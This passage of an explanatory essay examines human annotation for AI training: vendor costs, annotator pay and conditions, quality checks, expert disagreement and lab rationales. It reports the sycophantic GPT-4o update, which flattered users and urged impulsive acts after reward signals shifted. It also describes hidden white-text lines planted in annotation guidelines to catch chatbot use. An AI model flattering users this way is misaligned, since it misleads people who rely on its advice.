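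Another lab can also use a stolen rubric directly, by having an AI judge apply it to its own model's answers, without hiring any experts. Dzieza and Field report that people often spend ten hours or more refining one rubric, which may have over a dozen criteria, and that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a training run. The order sizes come from people in the data industry, who have an interest in making demand look large. But even 10,000 rubrics, at ten hours each and $100 an hour, would cost $10 million in pay alone.

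Such secrets do lose value. Data that fixes one model's faults may do little for another model or for next year's version of the same one. Labs also publish some of their rubrics. OpenAI released a medical test for AI models with nearly 50,000 criteria. In one example, a model earns points for telling the user to check an unresponsive neighbor's pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. A lab most needs to protect the criteria it has not yet trained on or announced.

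An internal data team can limit the damage from a leak. It can divide a project so that no vendor sees all of it, keep the rubric weights inside the lab, and write the final test in-house. But splitting the work among five vendors gives hackers five places to break in. xAI avoids this risk, at least for the tasks its own tutors do.

Users' privacy is also at stake. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without the users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A court has yet to test the allegation. Employing reviewers directly would give fewer companies access to the conversations, although users may not care much which company's staff read them.

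### Spending and pay

Dzieza and Field note that there are no good statistics on what labs spend on training data. They give a rough figure of more than $10 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. The figure comes from investors and industry insiders, so it is partly an estimate by people in the market.

If five labs split that sum equally, each spent $2 billion. In July 2026 Anthropic offered a data operations manager $270,000 a year. Fifty such managers would cost $13.5 million a year in salaries, less than 1% of the $2 billion, so a lab would recover their salaries if they kept it from wasting 1% of its spending. Actual budgets may be much smaller, but the comparison helps explain why labs that outsource annotation still pay well for people to supervise it.

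Vendors' revenue figures are more precise but easy to misread. According to financial documents seen by Weinberg and Hornstein, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. In September 2025, Foody announced annualized revenue of $500 million. Both figures can be right, because annualized revenue scales a recent period up to a full year, and a company growing this fast earned much less in the spring than in the autumn. Gross revenue also normally includes the money a vendor passes on to its workers. Handshake's $1 billion is both gross and annualized, and it comes from two people familiar with the company's finances.

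A lab that leaves its methods with an outside vendor could lose them if the vendor fails. Vendors often rely on a narrow group of customers, which is risky. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. The Australian company Appen once earned 80% of its revenue from five technology firms, and its market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025.

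Annotators' pay varies by a factor of ten. Highly qualified professionals can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), and the engineers on Project Marlin were paid near or above that rate. Surge AI, which became one of the two main suppliers of human ratings for chatbots, along with Scale, paid around $30 an hour, according to Dzieza and Field. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, data workers in the United States reported a median of $15 an hour.

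### Working conditions and the quality of the data

The study combines a survey of 160 workers with 15 interviews. Respondents were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Each week, 66% spent at least three hours at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said anyone paid them for this time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight without pay earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

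Other findings bear more directly on the data. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Many tasks came with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers who had to meet one felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics. The study concludes that such conditions lead to riskier AI systems, but it relies on workers' reports and did not measure the data they produced. The sample is also small, comes from a union that campaigns for these workers, and includes people who rate search results, so it is weak evidence about the conditions of a cardiologist on a Mercor project.

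Still, a short time limit could plausibly lead to a worse model. Suppose an annotator has five minutes to compare two long legal answers, but checking the cited cases would take fifteen. The annotator has to choose between the answers some other way, and the harm to the model depends on the method they use.

In the earlier example, 73% of annotators preferred answer A to answer B. If 40% of annotators run out of time and pick at random, A still wins about 64% of the comparisons. The reward model still learns that A is better, but by a smaller margin than it should. If the same 40% instead pick whichever answer is longer, and B is longer, A wins only about 44%, and the reward model learns that B is better. Collecting more comparisons under the same time limit would only reinforce this error.

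Poorly trained annotators who have never seen a worked example of a good rating each invent their own standard, so one annotator's high score may mean the same as another's middling score. When reviewers don't explain why they rejected a task, annotators tend to copy whatever was accepted before. Their ratings may then agree, but the data comes to reflect the reviewer's taste. Workers who fear losing access to tasks also have little reason to report that an instruction makes no sense. Some have a chatbot do the task, so the lab pays for human data and gets chatbot output.

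High pay doesn't remove all of these pressures. Bianet describes the well-paid professionals as expendable too. Being on the payroll doesn't guarantee security either. On a Friday night, xAI locked out tutors it employed directly.

A human data team can write minimum pay, paid training and realistic time limits into a vendor's contract, and can do some of the tasks itself to find out how long they take. It has to look for problems, because the survey's respondents worked through several layers of contractors, and a lab may not know what share of its money reaches the rater. The lab can't tell a careful annotator with too little time from a careless one by looking only at the finished comparisons. If it asks the vendor for a replacement, the new annotator will also have too little time.

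## How is expert judgment checked, and how far do experts agree?

A finished comparison doesn't show whether the annotator was careful, so data teams check annotators before, during and after the work. These checks work best on questions that have a right answer. On the open-ended questions that labs now hire experts for, two careful people often disagree, and the team has to work out why before deciding what to do with their judgments.

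### Checks before, during and after the work

A qualification test screens out candidates who do badly on a few sample tasks. OpenAI screened the InstructGPT annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. A test for the medication project would catch a pharmacist who doesn't know that some antibiotics are dangerous with warfarin. But it would miss people who had help with the test and people who start to hurry once they have the job. Selecting for agreement with the researchers also removes some people who disagree for good reasons.

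A calibration round on shared items brings out the places where people read the instructions differently, but not a mistake that everyone makes.

During collection, the team can hide items with known answers among the real ones. If it hides ten comparisons and requires eight correct choices, someone who picks at random passes about 5% of the time. Someone who guesses on half the items and gets the rest right passes 53% of the time, so ten hidden items are enough to catch most of the worst annotators but too few to reliably catch mediocre ones.

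Hidden items also tend to be easy, because the team needs to be sure of the answer, and they don't work for tasks that have no single right answer. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) rule out hidden items for their project at IBM, in which annotators held long conversations with a chatbot and corrected its replies against source documents. Two good conversations may have nothing in common, so an example conversation can't serve as an answer key.

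Teams can also check experts by giving several of them the same item and comparing their answers. For *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals on 520 business queries, about seven per query, and identified the queries with the most and least agreement. They also asked each person whether the query resembled their own work, which lets a team give less weight to, say, a tax specialist's opinion on a merger. Because seven opinions cost seven times as much as one, many projects collect only one on most items.

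After two or more annotators label the same items, a senior expert usually adjudicates, deciding who was right where they disagreed. This corrects slips, but the adjudicator never sees the items on which all the annotators made the same mistake. In an audit, someone rereads a sample of the accepted work, including items on which everyone agreed. Audits can reveal careless reviewers and standards that have drifted over months, but they are poor at finding rare faults. If 1% of the data is bad, an audit of 50 items will find no bad items about 60% of the time.

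These checks improve the data only if the results get back to the annotators. From May 2024 to May 2025, Rosenthal and colleagues compared two groups of annotators. IBM's own annotators talked directly with the researchers, while an outside group received instructions and feedback through a representative of an annotation service. The internal group spent longer on the task and produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. IBM paid the internal group by the hour and the outside group by the task, which may explain some of the difference.

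### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who choose without reading will still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

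Suppose two annotators compare answers A and B on 100 items. Each prefers A on 60 of them. They both choose A on 50 items and both choose B on 30, so they agree on 80. If each had kept the same 60–40 split but ignored the content, both would have chosen A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the items and B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.58$$

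The annotators got 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is less impressive than the 80% they started with.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa becomes much wider when most items get the same label. Suppose two annotators look for dangerous advice in 100 chatbot answers and each flags five, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90, so their raw agreement is 90%, even though they never agreed that an answer was dangerous. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. If four of their five flags had matched, raw agreement would have risen only to 98%, but kappa would have reached 0.79.

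Kappa can also expose sabotage, but only if other people judge the same items. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor for several AI companies who either chooses answers at random or deliberately picks the worst one. Choosing at random would produce a kappa near 0 with everyone else, and always picking the worst answer would produce a negative kappa.

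Kappa measures agreement between annotators, and annotators can agree on a wrong answer. Two pharmacists who learned the same outdated rule, for example, will have a high kappa on the items it covers.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The mental health study by Jafari and colleagues shows how little qualified people can agree. The researchers wrote prompts that varied in how severe the user's condition was and how openly the user described it. One invented user hints that his evenings have become "elaborate" and his mornings difficult, while another says he is drinking far too much. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

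Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, spent 90 minutes on calibration, including practice ratings and discussion of their differences. Each then scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 8,640 ratings. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

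For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead of kappa. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between the raters or error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or above is excellent.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean score from A | Mean score from B | Mean score from C |
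|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
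| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors | 0.269 | 0.525 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

A single psychiatrist's rating was unreliable on every factor. On boundaries, which covers whether the answer makes clear what an AI can and can't do, a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203, meaning agreement was lower than expected by chance.

The psychiatrists also disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. On a five-point scale, an individual rating differed from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings by an average of 0.60 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 points for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small.

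Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the psychiatrists' different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B asked whether the person would seek help afterward, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C put cultural context first, and held that an AI has to be explicit about its limits because it has no information about a user's circumstances.

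The ratings on boundaries fit this account closely. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4. In the interview, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The researchers doubt that more calibration or an adjudicator would have helped. The psychiatrists still disagreed after one calibration session, and longer discussion might only have taught them to conform. An adjudicator would have had to overrule someone's considered view of good care in a field where, according to B, no objective test can show whether a response is good.

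This explanation is convincing for boundaries but less so for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would have been a week later. The researchers also misread C's high scores on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw the most danger and was therefore the strictest rater throughout. In their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so by that scale C thought the answers were safer than A or B did.

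The low ICC values may not reflect large differences between raters' scores. If four competent models give mostly decent answers, there is little real variation for the raters to detect, and the ICC will be low even when their scores are close, just as a common answer lowered kappa in the earlier example. The figures may also overstate how much experts would disagree in preference comparisons, which the study did not collect. A psychiatrist who scores everything one point lower than a colleague will still choose the same answer from a pair. On boundaries, though, C scored nearly everything the same, so C's scores don't show which of two answers C would have preferred.

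Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession. Jafari and colleagues offer the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Low agreement in psychiatry also predates chatbots. The researchers cite field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which clinicians saw real patients in person and kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

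### OpenAI's clinicians

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reports that OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

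These raw agreement rates are not corrected for chance, and the correction depends on what share of responses each clinician found desirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. If each found half of the responses desirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each found 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

Agreement of 71% to 77% means that two clinicians reached opposite verdicts on roughly one response in four. These figures do not show much better agreement than the ICC values from the other study. When one clinician is stricter than another, their yes-or-no verdicts differ only if the response falls between their two standards, but their ratings on a five-point scale differ every time. However, OpenAI had its clinicians judge especially challenging conversations, and they would probably agree more often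 on ordinary ones.

OpenAI's main result is that the clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Disagreement among the clinicians doesn't invalidate this result, because a strict clinician and a lenient one can both see an improvement while disagreeing about how many bad responses remain. The disagreement matters more for claims about how many remain, such as that a model now responds acceptably nine times in ten. OpenAI also reports that an automated evaluation found the new model 92% compliant with the company's written guidelines on difficult mental health conversations. A clinician who disagrees with those guidelines could reject many of the compliant answers.

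### What averaging does to disagreement

Averaging helps when annotators disagree because one of them made a mistake. Suppose an answer deserves a 4 and three pharmacists give it 4, 4 and 1, because the third misread a dose. The average is 3. With nine pharmacists and one such mistake, the average would be 3.67. The median would be 4 in both cases. Averaging works as long as the mistakes are independent. It does not remove a shared mistake, such as favoring the longer answer, which looks like a consensus.

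Disagreement can also come from the rubric. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a validation exercise in which three people trained to grade business school cases each wrote their own rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics had about 11 criteria each, and pairs of rubrics differed by 3.6 criteria on average. On one case, the graders' scores for the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

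Suppose an answer makes the right recommendation and supports it with three of the four relevant figures. It scores 0% on a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer cites all four figures, and 75% on a rubric with a separate criterion for each figure. The graders may still have the same opinion of the answer. Averaging the two scores gives 37.5%, but that average would change with the number of graders who wrote each kind of rubric. The remedy is to rewrite the rubric and score the answer again.

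When competent experts hold different professional views, their average score may not match anyone's opinion. In the psychiatrists' rubric, a 4 on boundaries means the answer states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed, while a 2 means it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Psychiatrist A gave an answer a 4 and psychiatrist C gave it a 2. The average, 3, means a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction, which is not how either psychiatrist saw the answer.

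Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. The result would also depend on whom the lab hired. Two psychiatrists like A and one like C would give an average of 3.33, while one like A and two like C would give 2.67. Whoever recruits the panel therefore sets part of the model's standard of care, perhaps without knowing it. (Whether a lab ought to average such views at all is partly a moral question.)

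These causes overlap, even in the study's clearest example. The boundaries rubric has no score for an answer that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep. C apparently gave such answers a 2 for the missing disclaimer, while A gave many of them a 4 for their restraint. Asking separately about disclaimers and overstepping might have removed much of the disagreement about what the answers contained, but the psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether an AI must always say that it is not a professional.

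A team can separate the causes of disagreement with some extra work. If people score the same item differently a few weeks later, at least some of the disagreement is error. If two people understood the question differently, the instructions need rewriting. If they agree on what the question means and what the answer contains but still score the answer differently, they probably hold different views, and an adjudicator can only choose between them. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor before deciding whether to average, and sending the items with the most disagreement to people for further review.

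### Annotators who use AI

All of this assumes the annotators made the judgments themselves. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers were using language models to produce text, but that estimate is now old and came from a task chatbots do well.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often people use ChatGPT to respond to paid research studies. They obtained the chat histories of 408 people who took part in such studies on the platform Prolific and used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the chat times to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and used a model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to a response. About 68% of the participants had used it on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and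 that share did not rise over the three years.

The 21 heaviest ChatGPT users, 5% of the group, produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Even they appear to have used it on only about 5% or 6% of their own submissions.

People underreport using AI on studies. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% admitted to ever doing so, and a method that hides individual answers raised the figure only to 14%. Yet 63% of the sample used ChatGPT every week. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as in the group that shared its histories, that would be 43% of the whole sample.

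Prolific's safeguards caught almost none of the AI-assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of them for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions visibly prohibiting AI. Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. A detector of this kind would also miss AI use in preference comparisons, since those are choices.

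The 1% figure may be too low for lab work. Sehgal and colleagues could see only participants' ChatGPT use, although most also used other AI services, and they studied research surveys and experiments, not model training. They also found more AI use on longer and better-paid tasks, and expert annotation is both. Writing a demonstration or a rubric also gives an annotator more reason to ask a chatbot for help than ticking a box does. However, they selected regular ChatGPT users, who probably rely on it more than other workers, and this would raise the figure.

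*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed at least one AI-written answer. They mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, signs that miss people who use AI carefully and may implicate honest workers. Six of the 44 kept the AI-written answers in their data without any special treatment.

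Prolific's study of a related problem, AI agents that fill in whole surveys, is more optimistic. It concluded that this is not yet happening on a large scale, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that agents could fill in surveys this way, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and that outside researchers can't test its detection tool.

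For the labs' own projects, the evidence consists of individual cases and doesn't show how much AI-written material gets through. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, one of whom had lost the job for using AI. Another said that people use it "all the time" and that managers constantly dismiss them for it. Under internal rules, reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the rules describe as unreliable, or tell annotators what made them suspicious. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit chatbots and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

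Some researchers set traps to catch annotators who use chatbots. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes annotation guidelines with lines of white text on a white background. An annotator wouldn't see them, but a chatbot would read them as instructions if the annotator pasted in the whole document. The researchers added these lines after they caught an annotator using a language model in the pilot. The trap fails if the annotator retypes the question or copies only part of the page.

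Annotators' use of AI is particularly damaging because it can defeat the other checks. An annotator with a good chatbot may pass the qualification test and the hidden items. Two annotators who paste the same pair of answers into the same chatbot will usually agree with each other, so kappa can rise as chatbot output replaces human judgment. The lab may then mistake AI feedback for independent evidence of how good its models are.

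A lab can usually show that a person submitted the work, but calling the data human also implies that the person made the judgment. A pharmacist who uses a chatbot to look up a dose and then decides which answer is safer has made the judgment, but one who asks the chatbot which answer is safer has not. Their submissions look the same, so to tell them apart the team has to watch some of the work as it happens or ask annotators to defend their choices in conversation.

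## What reasons are given for keeping people in contact with the models?

A lab needs to know whether a pharmacist or a chatbot made a judgment only if it needs a person's judgment. The labs' hiring implies that they do. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says outright in its job postings for human data staff that the work can't be fully automated, and OpenAI doesn't say so in its writing about its models' rules either.

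### What the labs say

OpenAI tells software engineers applying to its human data team that its mission includes training models that "deeply understand and reflect human preferences". Its posting for program managers describes programs that capture "the depth of human intent", though the same team also generates synthetic data. The engineer hired through OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Human Data* would invent systems that "maximize the utility of human feedback", which could mean getting the same benefit from fewer people. According to OpenAI's *Research Program Manager*, a posting for adversarial testing, the team's purpose is also to design evaluations and look for vulnerabilities in the models.

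Anthropic writes that its outside experts' work "directly shapes what Claude can do and how safely it does it". That describes what the experts do today. A lab could believe all of these statements and still expect to automate the work next year. (A vendor's assurance that labs will always need experts would count for even less than a job posting, because the vendor profits from the demand.)

OpenAI comes closest to an argument in principle when it discusses the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) asks whether an advanced model could work out the right behavior from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". It concedes that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but argues that for ethics and values, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".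 If the short goal were the only rule, the model would decide what to refuse and people would have nothing specific to debate.

This is an argument for having people choose the rules, and it doesn't require OpenAI to hire annotators. The people who choose the rules are mostly OpenAI's employees. Dozens of them have written parts of the Spec, anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

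OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Annotators are not part of this chain, although their judgments may have been used to train the model to follow it.

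### The target is what people want

The most common reason in the postings is that a model should do what people want, so the lab has to ask people. But the lab often doesn't have to ask them each time, because it can use a reward model to predict what they want.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a test of how well a model's rankings of answers predict people's. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them five to twenty prompts whose best answer people could reasonably disagree about. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt by their own preference and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy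 theories.

The model predicted 80% of these preferences from a written document, which suggests that a lab doesn't need a person for every judgment. But OpenAI points out that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, so some of its success came from people the company had asked earlier. OpenAI also needed the participants to measure the model's accuracy and to find the topics where it did worse.

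Checking a prediction takes far fewer judgments than training a model to make it. With 1,000 independent judgments, a lab can estimate an agreement rate near 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points. The lab would have to repeat this check regularly as people's wishes and uses of the model change, but that doesn't justify a permanent workforce of thousands.

Users should also be the ones asked what they want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as their decision. An annotator who reads the email months later knows less about what the user wants than the model does, because the model can ask.

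### Knowledge that experts can't write down

A pharmacist may look at a list of medications and suspect that the patient takes a painkiller every day, although the label says "as needed". The pharmacist might mention the dose and the refill dates as reasons but be unable to give a rule. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. People seldom write it down, so a model can't learn much of it from books and web pages.

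In a 2022 passage that Coyne quotes, researchers at Anthropic similarly described human feedback as especially useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". The pharmacist can say which of two answers is better without explaining why, and the reward model can learn the pattern from many such choices.

But if this works, the pharmacist is no longer the only source of the pharmacist's knowledge. A lab then has a good reason to hire experts once, and to collect comparisons from them as well as rubrics. It needs them again only if they have learned something new, perhaps about a drug that came out last year, or if they know things that their comparisons don't reveal. When experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did, the lab can't easily tell whether a judgment reflects unwritten knowledge or personal habit.

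OpenAI's survey provides a small piece of evidence that people can see things a model misses. The company tried two ways of turning the participants' answers into changes to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the rankings based on the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes.

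OpenAI found that the researcher's version allowed for creative thinking that the automated version "could not reliably replicate". In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated version missed this. OpenAI gives only that example and doesn't count what each version missed. OpenAI used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researcher's version is also hard to scale, because one person can read the reasons of 1,000 participants but not of a million.

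### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A person who spends an afternoon with a model may notice a problem that metrics miss because nobody thought to measure it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that tested this argument.

The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

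Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, and the signal from the buttons scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the button signal has 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.4 to 0.2. If the main signal's weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and training starts to reward flattery.

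Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. The company's safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so they weren't designed to find a model that was too agreeable.

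Experts inside OpenAI also spent time talking with the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and OpenAI relied partly on their "judgment and taste". Some said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, citing the positive reaction of users in the trial. In its account, OpenAI calls this decision "the wrong call".

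The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards the company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

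The testers were the only people to raise a warning before the release, and OpenAI concluded that they had picked up on a blind spot in its metrics. But OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and the Model Spec already discouraged flattery. An automated test might have caught the problem without any testers, but the release process didn't include one. Once people have identified a fault, a lab can often build a test for it, but it still needs people to find faults that no one has identified yet.

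The warning is also hard to weigh, because "slightly off" doesn't identify a problem and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers said something similar about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about most of them, the company could have learned little from their unease about this one. People also made the final decision, so having people involved did not prevent the mistake. The testers could advise against the release but could not stop it.

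User approval, the signal that most misled OpenAI, also came from people. The thumbs-up ratings and the A/B test both recorded what users liked, and both favored the worse model. OpenAI says in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant and press the thumbs-up button, but they find out whether the advice was good only after they have rated it.

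The testers, by contrast, compared the model's general behavior with written principles, so they could dislike an answer that a user would enjoy. Asking more people which answer they immediately preferred would not have helped. OpenAI also says that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Its tests had not kept up with this change, which made the flattery more dangerous.

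### What users' corrections add

A thumbs-up carries very little information, but users also explain what is wrong. For example, a user might tell the model that its database command would delete every account, not just the inactive ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether such remarks help a model correct its answers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026).

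The study began with 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and with answers from OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash planted one of four kinds of error in each answer: reversing cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing one name or number with another, or reversing a logical condition. This gave 2,000 flawed answers. For each, Gemini also wrote a comment of the kind a user might make, explaining how to fix the error.

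Two models, Gemini 3 Flash itself and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the flawed answers, once with the comment and once without. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases from real conversations, using the users' own comments. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

The same stronger model also compared the two revisions without seeing the comment, and either chose one as better or marked them as tied. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the revision made with the comment was the right choice, because it fixed the problem and the other did not.

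| Source of the problem | Model making the revision | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | AI judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real conversation | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversation | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the two rates for Qwen on planted errors are 42.7% and 77.9%.)

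Comments helped both models, especially the weaker one. In a smaller test, the models were told only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. The share of planted errors they fixed rose by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen.

The judge's failures matter more for whether people are necessary. If an AI judge doesn't rate an answer higher after a user's correction has improved it, a lab that relies on the judge may conclude that users' corrections are worthless. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge tended to favor changes in style, which were more common in revisions made without comments. Revisions made with comments changed more of the substance.

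Gemini 3 Flash also judged Qwen's revisions. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but only 72.2% when it had needed the comment. A model is apparently also worse at recognizing errors in another model's work when it can't fix those errors unaided.

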